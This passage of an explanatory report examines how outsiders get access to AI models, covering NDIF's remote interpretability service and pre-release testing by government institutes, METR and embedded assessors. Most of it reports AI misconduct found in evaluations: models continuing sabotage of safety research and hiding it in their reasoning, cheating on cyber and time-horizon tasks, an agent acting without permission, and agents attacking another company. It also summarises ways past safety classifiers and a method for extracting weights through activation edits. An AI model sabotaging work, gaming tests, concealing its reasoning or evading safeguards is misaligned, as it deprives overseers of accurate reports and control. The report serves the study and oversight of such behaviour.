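NDIF has no employee who reads each experiment before it runs, as Dailymotion did. It controls who may connect, and the software limits what a request can do:

| Restriction | How it works | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The researcher logs in and gets a free access key | NDIF's computing time |
| Model licence | The researcher's laptop must first download the model's description from Hugging Face, a site where the model's provider decides who may have it | The provider's terms |
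| Permitted modules | Submitted code may import only certain Python modules | The server |
| Separate parameters | Each researcher works with a copy of the parameters | Other researchers' results |
| Saved values only | Everything not marked `.save()` stays on the server | Network capacity |

*The Fabric* limits NDIF's NSF-funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, although NDIF's *Get Started* says all its models are "open for public use". Anyone can run the software on their own hardware.

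The licence check depends on files on the user's laptop. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, users can't submit a request without the model's description, and they need the provider's approval to get it. But the description is a small set of files that doesn't include the weights, and someone who got a copy from a friend might pass the check. This would hardly matter for an open model.

The copied parameters keep researchers who share a model from interfering with each other. If one researcher sets all the activations in layer 10 to zero, NDIF keeps that change inside the request that made it. Without this separation, another researcher using the model at the same time would be studying a broken model and might not notice. The copies don't keep the weights secret, because they contain the same numbers, but NDIF doesn't need to keep them secret.

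NDIF's introductory pages give no figures for limits on an experiment's run time, memory use or downloads. The technical documentation lists a section on the limitations of remote execution, so there are probably some caps. In the European pilot, Heithoff and colleagues were still planning user roles and quotas.

NDIF offers little protection for researchers' own confidential information. It has to process their prompts in readable form, so its staff could in principle see them, just as a company's staff could see prompts sent through its ordinary interface.

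### How fast it runs

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared running an experiment on NDIF with running it on one's own machine. They ran activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, using OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

On the researchers' own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. On NDIF, loading took almost no time because the model was already loaded, but patching had a roughly constant delay for sending the request and getting the result back. As a result, NDIF was slower for the smallest models and faster for those with 3 billion parameters or more.

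In a comparison with Petals, a system in which volunteers each run a few layers of a large model, NDIF performed about as well on plain prompting and was much faster at patching. Petals can't alter activations on the volunteers' machines, so it has to send them to the researcher, who changes them and sends them back. NDIF makes the change where the model runs and returns only the final measurement.

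The largest model in the comparison had 66 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that justify the service. Researchers on the live service also have to wait in a queue, and the wait can easily be longer than the time a faster run saves. NNsight lets them bundle several runs into one request so they wait only once, as in the patching example.

### What people have done with it

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example of an experiment that nobody could run through a chat interface. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value. The model, which computes many thousands of such values for each word, then completed the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

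Lincroft and colleagues used NDIF to test whether people without technical training could study a model's internals. They began with 13 philosophy graduate students, who worked on Llama 3.1 8B. The students used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to earlier layers to estimate roughly which word the model would choose if processing stopped at that layer.

One student tested a model for gender stereotypes with a prompt that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then left the model to pair "pilot". The model's answer began with "co", presumably for the harmless "copilot". But several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, which an auditor who saw only the output would have missed.

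This is only a hint, as the student acknowledged. The logit lens can show that a word was available to the model, but not whether the model used it, and one prompt can't establish a general pattern. Nine of the ten students who finished the exercise found something that looked interesting, but they struggled to turn single prompts into experiments that could support a conclusion.

Lincroft and colleagues then built PatchLens, a web page where people can patch an activation by dragging it from one prompt to another. They tested it with 61 non-experts, about half of whom instead used a popular teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in the browser. The test of what participants had learned was inconclusive, but PatchLens users found the work less mentally demanding, and 21 of 32 tried prompts of their own, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. These results are more relevant to teaching than to the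 study of language models. Several of the researchers also work on NDIF.

The European pilot is a better guide to how specialists use the software, because its organisers picked people with interpretability experience. They chose 16 of 29 applicants, from seven countries. Besides using patching and the logit lens, the researchers trained probes and traced circuits, which are groups of components that carry out one task together. By the end, their use had peaked at more than 700 requests in a day.

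Respondents were mostly pleased, and all of them wanted to keep their access. There were few of them, possibly only six or twelve, since several of the reported figures are multiples of a sixth, such as 83.3%. Heithoff and colleagues report mainly on how the service worked and say little about what anyone discovered with it.

### What users could not do

Researchers in the pilot complained that downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes, that some models crashed when run across several GPUs, and that others froze for a while. They also couldn't switch between models mid-session, which slowed comparisons.

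They also wanted support for dictionary learning on the server, in which researchers train a second, smaller network to break activations down into parts that people can understand. This training requires many activations. For one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for 10 million tokens take up 328 gigabytes. Downloading that much data is impractical, so the training has to run on the server.

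Some of these problems came from a university server, and better hardware would solve them. A more basic limit is that NDIF can offer only models whose owners have released them. The largest model featured in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than two years old. Both open and closed models have since overtaken it. Researchers can use it to learn how large language models tend to work, but not to check whether the latest Claude or Gemini recognises that it is being tested, because the answer may differ between models.

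### Bau's plan for closed models

Bau hoped from the start to extend this access to closed models. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) proposed that companies could put their models on a service like NDIF, where researchers could read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune without receiving the weights. The NSF's service would be a neutral host at first, since it doesn't compete with AI companies, and others could join later.

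To stop researchers from copying the weights, Bau relied on contracts and an egress limit, which caps how much data users can download. A very large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while the result of an experiment may be a few kilobytes, so a host can set a cap that barely affects research but makes theft very slow. Bau suggested that a thief would need all users' combined download allowance for many months or years, which a watchful host would notice.

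Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran their comparison with Petals over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. Without a cap, someone could steal all 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B at that speed in 3 hours and 45 minutes.

#### How much research fits under a cap

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because its dimensions are public. Each layer passes on 16,384 numbers for every token. At two bytes each, that is 32,768 bytes, or 32 kilobytes. Saving them at all 126 layers takes

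$$32{,}768 \times 126 = 4{,}128{,}768 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.1 \text{ MB per token}$$

The weights take up 810 gigabytes, so the activations equal them in size after

$$\frac{810 \times 10^9}{4{,}128{,}768} \approx 196{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

That is about as much text as a long novel, or 1,000 prompts of 196 tokens each. Many ordinary studies use more, so a researcher who downloaded everything would soon be hard to distinguish from a thief.

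But most researchers don't need everything. A test-awareness direction like the one Heidari and colleagues computed would take up 32 kilobytes for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, no matter how many prompts were used to compute it. If the server does the averaging, only the result has to leave the server.

The harder part is choosing the cap, because many people share the service. Suppose it has 1,000 users:

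| Daily cap per user | Averaged vectors a user can take | Tokens with full activations | Time for one user to take 810 GB | Time for all 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 MB | 137 | 1 | 493 years | 6 months |
| 33 MB | 1,000 | 8 | 68 years | 25 days |
| 1 GB | 30,500 | 242 | 2.2 years | 19 hours |

Only the cap in the first row meets Bau's standard of many months for all users combined. Under that cap, a researcher could download 137 averaged vectors a day, which is enough for a lot of work, but the full activations of only one token. Researchers who want to explore or graph the raw data, or look for anything unexpected in it, would have to do that on the server too.

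The last column may be too strict a standard, because a thief is unlikely to control all 1,000 accounts, and a host that checks identities could make it hard to open even ten. But a thief doesn't need the weights at full precision. Compressing them to four bits each usually does only modest damage to a model's abilities. It would shrink them to about 203 gigabytes and cut every time in the table by three quarters.

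#### Equal bytes, unequal information

Comparing activations and weights by size in bytes can mislead in both directions. Activations for 196,000 tokens of ordinary text are highly repetitive, and someone who has them can't use them to run the model on a new prompt.

A researcher who can also change activations is in a much stronger position. Much of a language model consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. NNsight lets researchers set the input of that step and save the output. Suppose they set the input to *eᵢ*, a list with a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. Then

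$$W e_i = w_i$$

where *wᵢ* is column *i* of the matrix. The output is a piece of the model's weights. If the researcher repeats this for every position, the outputs make up the whole matrix, even if the server never lets anyone open the file that contains the weights.

Casper and colleagues warned about this kind of leak in general terms. The egress limit still slows it, because the columns together take up as many bytes as the matrix. A matrix with 16,384 rows and columns takes up 537 megabytes, so under the 33-megabyte daily cap a thief would need 16 days to copy it, and the model has hundreds of large matrices. The host could also look for inputs like *eᵢ*, which rarely occur in honest work, but a thief could avoid detection by sending random inputs instead and solving for the matrix afterwards.

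A download cap offers much less protection for secrets that contain little data. The number and width of a model's layers fit in a few bytes, and NNsight currently gives them to every user in step 1. OpenMined has suggested that NNsight could help hide a model's architecture, but the client would first have to stop downloading the model's description.

Distillation is another gap, because a million 1,000-word answers take up only about 6 gigabytes. Paying customers can already collect answers, so the added risk comes mostly from access to the model's internals, which may help someone train a better imitation.

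A researcher who can change activations may be able to switch off a model's refusals and generate harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon, which would fit in less space than one averaged vector. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that tools like theirs could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. To prevent such misuse, the host would have to vet users and monitor what they generate.

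#### Where the weights would sit

For a company, the greatest risk may be copying its weights to somebody else's computers in the first place. An egress limit restrains users, but it doesn't stop a dishonest administrator or an intruder who breaks out of the sandbox and finds a connection the limit doesn't cover. NNsight's apparent change from graphs to source code would be most harmful here. On today's NDIF, an attacker who escaped the sandbox could disrupt the service or read other people's experiments. If the same machine held a closed model, the attacker could also reach its weights.

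The company could avoid this by running the software in its own data centre. NDIF's code is public, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could technically offer this kind of access while keeping their parameters secret. Garçon suggests they are right about the basic engineering, since Anthropic built remote access to model internals for its own staff years ago. But the host would no longer be neutral, because the company would see every prompt and could refuse any researcher, as Dailymotion and LinkedIn could.

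NDIF has not yet used the proposed egress limit to protect the secret weights of any company's closed model. Its own pages describe only open models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list the lack of access to models like GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation.

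## Access by agreement before release: government institutes and contracted evaluators

Bau wanted a neutral host for closed models, but the companies have kept their models on their own servers and let a few outside testers use them there, sometimes weeks before release. Because the testers never receive the weights, the companies don't need an enclave or egress limit to protect them. They rely on contracts, vetting and trust to protect their other secrets.

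Two government institutes test AI models before release: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private evaluators also do this under contract, notably METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI agents can do on their own. The companies take part voluntarily, so all of these testers depend on them for continued access.

### From two companies to five

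UK AISI began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24, according to the institute's list of its own posts. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart, since renamed CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

CAISI at first had agreements with only Anthropic and OpenAI, then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. The Next Web reported that it had done more than 40 evaluations since 2024. The British institute announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, says the British institute has evaluated more than 30 models.

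An evaluation can be a few days of automated testing or several weeks of attacks by specialists, so these totals are a poor measure of how closely anyone examined a given model.

### What the two institutes have received

In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed what the institute needed. It wanted the version of the model that the public would get and a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk regularly with the company's own testers about their results.

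The helpful-only version matters because refusals hide what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about growing a pathogen and the model refuses 95 of them. The evaluator learns that the model usually refuses, but not whether it could have answered. If a user later finds a way past the refusals, the danger depends on how well the model can answer those 95 questions.

The companies' and institutes' own accounts, and one press report, document the following access:

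| Date of account | Developer | Recipient | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Both institutes | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Both institutes | o1 before release |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | "Third party assessors" | Early o3 checkpoints (versions saved during training) and final candidates for release |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Both institutes | Prototype safeguards, models with and without protection, helpful-only models, safeguard designs and scores |
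| November 2025 | Anthropic | UK institute | Pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | UK institute | Pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, with reasoning traces |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | UK institute | Claude Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards off |

The o3 entry comes from OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI named both government institutes, METR and two other private firms as its partners, but didn't specify who received which version. It is reasonable to infer that the institutes had the early checkpoints.

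A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that many current models generate before their final answer. The UK institute compared models' reasoning traces with their answers in its April 2026 tests, so it must have had access to the traces.

None of these accounts mentions activations, gradients or weights, and none confirms that either institute got the fine-tuning access that the UK institute had asked for. The UK institute studies model internals and has released a tool for this, vllm-lens, but Pour Demain's enclave work ran it on an open model. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator based in London, argues that outsiders need white-box access because models can recognise tests.

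Anthropic's 2025 package is hard to place on the three-level scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The testers mostly sent prompts and read answers, which is close to the lowest level. But they could test several versions of the model, and they had far more information about the safeguards than black-box testers usually get.

### Getting ready for a short window

A company that has set a launch date won't usually wait for a slow evaluator. The UK institute therefore does as much as possible before the model arrives. Its 2024 account describes roughly this routine:

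1. Researchers write the tests, decide how to score them and run them on public models for comparison.
2. They draft the report in advance, including the kinds of headline findings they expect, and senior staff review it.
3. Once the model arrives, automated tests look for worrying changes in a few days. With checking and reporting, this stage takes one to two weeks.
4. If the automated tests find something, staff spend another one to two weeks on attacks and techniques suited to that model.
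5. A large jump in ability, or an alarming finding, leads to several more weeks of work by outside experts, sometimes with trials that measure how much the model helps people do a dangerous task.
6. The institute reports to the company before release.

The institute described these stages as an ideal it was still working towards. If they run one after another, a worrying model takes two to four weeks to reach the deepest stage, which then needs several more weeks. METR got GPT-5 four weeks before release, according to its report on the model. An evaluator given four weeks would have had little or no time for the deepest stage. METR had even less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini earlier in 2025 and complained about it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

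The British institute has considered testing an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the one due for release. This would give it more time, but it would have to show that the two models were similar enough for the results to apply to the released one. Companies often change a model late in training, and a small change in how readily it refuses requests could greatly affect the results of a safeguards test.

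Short tests can also underestimate a model's abilities, because agents do better when testers let them work for longer. In a July 2026 summary of its work on computing budgets, the institute reported that raising the usual caps changed both the abilities it measured and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

The security measures are mostly procedural. Each group of staff has a named list, and people see only what their job requires. The institute gives each company and each test a separate code name, so that someone who overhears a conversation can't easily tell which unreleased model it concerns. It also hires specialists to look for weaknesses in its systems by attacking them.

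To protect its test questions, the institute wants companies to promise not to log them. OpenMined's enclaves were meant to replace this same promise. The institute also wants to tell companies enough for them to trust and act on its findings, without revealing its full method. A company that fixes only the examples it has seen could improve its model's score without making the model safer.

### Attacks on Anthropic's safeguards

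The fullest account of what governments have done with their access comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that monitor conversations for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests.

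Anthropic let the government testers start with an unprotected model and add safeguards step by step, so they could develop an attack and then adapt it to each new safeguard. Anthropic also gave them descriptions of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on which requests the classifiers should block.

The testers could see the classifiers' scores too. Suppose a classifier blocks any message that scores above 0.5. If it blocks three wordings of a request, an ordinary attacker sees only three refusals, but a tester who sees scores of 0.97, 0.90 and 0.62 knows that the third wording nearly worked and can build on it.

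With this help, the government teams found several kinds of flaw:

- False notes in a prompt, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content, got past the classifiers completely.
- A universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way the classifiers couldn't detect.
- Ciphers and swapped characters disguised forbidden requests.
- Attackers could split a harmful phrase into pieces that each looked innocent.
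- An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one by trying variations.

Anthropic patched the first flaw. The second led it to redesign its safeguards, because fixing that single attack would have left similar ones open.

The account is credible partly because it is unflattering. But it omits the number of flaws, the success rates and the time the testers needed, so a reader can't tell whether a typical jailbreak took an afternoon or a month. Because the testers had much more help than a criminal would, their results are a better guide to where the defences were weak than to how soon someone would have broken them. Anthropic adds that the testers found some of the flaws only after release.

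OpenAI's models have been through similar tests. According to CEPA, the British institute tested GPT-5 before its release and discovered over a dozen weaknesses that could have let people make biological weapons, all of which OpenAI then fixed. The claim about weapons is probably too strong, because a person who used a jailbreak to get blocked information would still need materials and laboratory skill.

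### Would Claude sabotage safety research?

The UK institute has also tested how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. AI companies increasingly give their models research work, including work meant to make later models safer. A model that did this work badly without anyone noticing could make those later models more dangerous.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models in simulated safety research. They used pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The team wrote 297 scenarios in which each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to finish a task alone. The scenarios varied the research's purpose and method, and whether it threatened the model's own continued operation. Other language models graded the records, and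 people reviewed the grades.

The researchers found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four models. This is good news, though it is weaker than it may sound. Treat each scenario as one independent trial, and suppose a model sabotages a share *p* of such tasks. Its chance of getting through all 297 without doing so is

$$(1-p)^{297}$$

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 5%, so the result is fairly strong evidence against rates above 1%. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so the model would probably pass. A company that gave such a model 10,000 research tasks a day would see about ten acts of sabotage a day. Running each scenario repeatedly would make the evidence stronger, while similarities between scenarios would make it weaker.

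A second test started with the sabotage already under way. A separate model wrote a record of an agent undermining its task, and the researchers cut the record off partway. The tested model received it as its own history. It could then point out the problem and correct it, or carry on. UK AISI's summary gives these results:

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoning and answer disagreed |
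|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |

The last column covers only cases in which the model continued the sabotage and its supposed history included reasoning about the sabotage. In 65% of these, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage in private and presented its work as innocent. If that share held for all cases in which it continued, Mythos Preview would have hidden sabotage in about 4.6% of the test runs, compared with at most 0.3% for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why the model did this.

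A model in real use might never inherit such a history, but it could if a company had one model take over another's unfinished work. The comparison between models is also useful even if the rates don't hold in practice. An evaluator who saw only the answers could have caught some of the sabotage, but couldn't have measured how often the reasoning contradicted the answer.

All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the researchers asked them to. They may not have noticed the difference during the test itself, but if they did, that could partly explain why they didn't attempt sabotage unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had studied both this ability and the tendency to sabotage in an earlier round of testing, which included the pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 that UK AISI had described in November 2025. Earlier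 models had often refused to help with safety research, whereas Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did.

#### Missing reasoning

Reasoning traces don't always reveal cheating. The institute also tests models on hacking exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases, because it reasons at length only on some tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol left traces, but in 40% of its cheating cases they contained no sign of the forbidden action.

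Testers who can read a model's reasoning may still be unable to tell why it acted. The institute often found the record of what the agent did to be better evidence than what it wrote about its plans.

The institute also uses the hacking exercises to measure ability. In spring 2026, it tested GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. In September, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampered without permission with software that other people would install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had turned off the developer's cyber safeguards for its tests of Mythos 5, including the runs that led to its July 2026 incident.

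### An unpublished American framework

The American side has published less about its methods. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, a newsletter article, says that CAISI's reviews involve attacks on the models, tests of ways to bypass the safeguards, shared datasets and access to proprietary models. CAISI has also said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, which agrees with Anthropic's account. The Next Web says that CAISI's 40-odd evaluations "presumably" also influenced government policy, but this is an inference.

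In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for reviewing the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others accepted the framework at a White House meeting in August, according to Fortune (2026). Participation is voluntary. The administration doesn't plan to publish the text, so the public doesn't know which models it covers, what thresholds they have to reach, or which "trusted partners" get early access to them.

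Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. In September, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages, though he described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

The need to keep dangerous test questions secret doesn't justify hiding the model size that triggers a review or the names of the companies on a list. Smaller AI developers need to know the threshold to plan for it. Tech Policy Press accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous, but argues that they aren't independent of industry influence and that outside researchers should also study subjects such as data privacy.

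### The refusal over Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the report, which described concern inside the institute and the wider British government. The Cabinet Office responded only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and neither side said the relationship was over.

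Ticong reports no reason from Anthropic for the refusal. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, on the grounds that people could misuse its abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and was working to widen access. This restriction can't fully explain the refusal, because Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations and the British institute had still tested it.

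Another possible reason is the July incident, in which a Mythos 5 agent acted without permission during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic had since paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. The timing fits, but neither Anthropic nor the British government has confirmed a link. A pause in cyber evaluations also wouldn't explain why the institute couldn't test the model for other risks.

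The institute could still test Claude Fable 5.1, the public version, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the work that Mythos 5.1 will do for vetted researchers. Testing it after release could uncover a jailbreak, but couldn't easily show what the model would do without those blocks. Anthropic would also receive the results too late to change the safeguards before launch.

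CEPA calls London the best place for an independent appraisal of the next AI scare. The institute's record supports that, and it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of Mythos Preview. But CEPA also notes that the institute can't impose decisions on companies, and the refusal shows that it can't require a test.

### What METR saw, and who could edit its reports

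Private evaluators have the same weakness, and they also have to negotiate what they may publish. METR has been unusually open about its terms:

| Work | What METR saw | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model, from four weeks before release | OpenAI reviewed the report |
| Review of OpenAI's safety study of its gpt-oss models, October 2025 | The published study and an earlier draft | OpenAI reviewed the post and had one reference removed |
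| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | The companies' best internal models, raw reasoning and internal information | Each company could redact its own information, but none could veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |

The reference that OpenAI removed in 2025 was to changes between the draft and the published study. METR (2025) had mentioned these changes to show how OpenAI responded to one of its recommendations. OpenAI considered the contents of drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some evidence of what the review had achieved.

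#### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a poor measurement despite generous access. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version, apparently one with its safeguards removed, and let METR read the model's full reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) then had to decide how to count such cases:

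| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR didn't treat any of the estimates as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on the general trend in the field and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had provided.

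METR was somewhat reassured that people had noticed the cheating, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. The argument is reasonable for a model whose cheating is easy to spot. METR admits that it would weaken if later models looked better behaved, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. It says that testing this would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

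METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides had an informal understanding that the review was meant to check for confidential information. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

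#### The four-company pilot

METR had better access terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it on which internal facts could be published, and then released a joint report that none of the companies had the right to approve.

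METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't have kept it going against serious efforts to stop them. A customer with ordinary access could not have investigated this, because the answer depends partly on how closely each company watches its own agents.

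The pilot had its own loopholes. A company could leave without any announcement at any time before it approved the release of its information. If five companies had joined and one had left after reading a harsh private report, the public would have seen four fairly reassuring cases and never heard of the fifth. METR also let companies remove details, and mentioned a removal only if it thought the detail was highly relevant to its conclusions.

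METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An academic might also leave out such claims, but wouldn't normally worry about losing access to the subject of the next study.

A May 2026 review is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it is shown. METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on the dangers of automating AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. In its updated review, METR added that much of the evidence was not public and that it hadn't examined whether Anthropic was right to withhold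 it.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

During 2026 the companies began to offer a closer form of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late. That summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Apollo says a final check couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development than the stage outside testers usually see.

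GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues more broadly that many risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally, and that an evaluator can study this better from inside the company, where the company can also apply stronger security. GovAI wants these assessments to run continuously, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo and METR, along with Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. The terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested.

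Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the agreement. From early December 2026, Transluce staff have six weeks in OpenAI's offices, on OpenAI's devices, to examine the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each person beforehand, and Transluce takes no payment. The assessors can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning and study a large number of past transcripts. They may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse.

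Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This publication ban removes much of the benefit that GovAI and Apollo expect from embedded work. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model, it could tell the board's safety committee, which gets the full report, but it couldn't tell the public until it found the same problem in a released model.

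Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo has six people and four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

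METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. It will get versions of the model saved during the run and the monitoring records. METR can choose its priorities within that run, but the agreement doesn't cover other runs in the first phase.

Goodfire's work is the clearest case in which an outside organisation will study the internals of a closed commercial model. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

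Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. She thought only two of the four could talk to employees. Those conversations matter because employees can point out problems an outsider wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

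More than 100 researchers and others signed a proposed standard, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), two months before OpenAI's announcement. It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no significant other business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings. Transluce's unpaid work meets the last condition, but a ban on publishing one class of results is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

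### When access produces evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, asks how to ensure that promised access leads to useful results. The distinction in its title is sound. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an unrestricted version of it and the model's reasoning, but still couldn't measure the model's time horizon. The British institute had pre-release snapshots of Claude but couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. More time with the models would have helped only if the evaluators had also had better tests.

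The institute needed reasoning traces to find out how often Mythos Preview disguised its sabotage, and the government teams needed prototype classifiers to find flaws before criminals could use them. Outsiders can't check the evidence from the classifier tests, but that hardly matters because Anthropic can see whether a jailbreak works. The same secrecy is a much bigger problem when a company or an evaluator tells the public that a model is safe.

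Voluntary access has therefore worked well for finding faults but less well for reassuring people who weren't involved in the testing. METR argues that the informal approach lets evaluators try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That was a good argument in 2024, when the institutes were still working out what to ask for, but it is weaker now that the British institute has published its requirements and tested dozens of models. A company can still launch a model without giving the institute access first, and it doesn't have to explain why publicly.

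A legal right of access would fix that problem, though it wouldn't improve the tests. In 2024 the British institute thought the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, and the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests this is still true. Until the tests improve, evaluators can at least publish the gaps in their access. Transluce has promised to list what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

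## Keeping tested models contained: the UK institute's July 2026 incident

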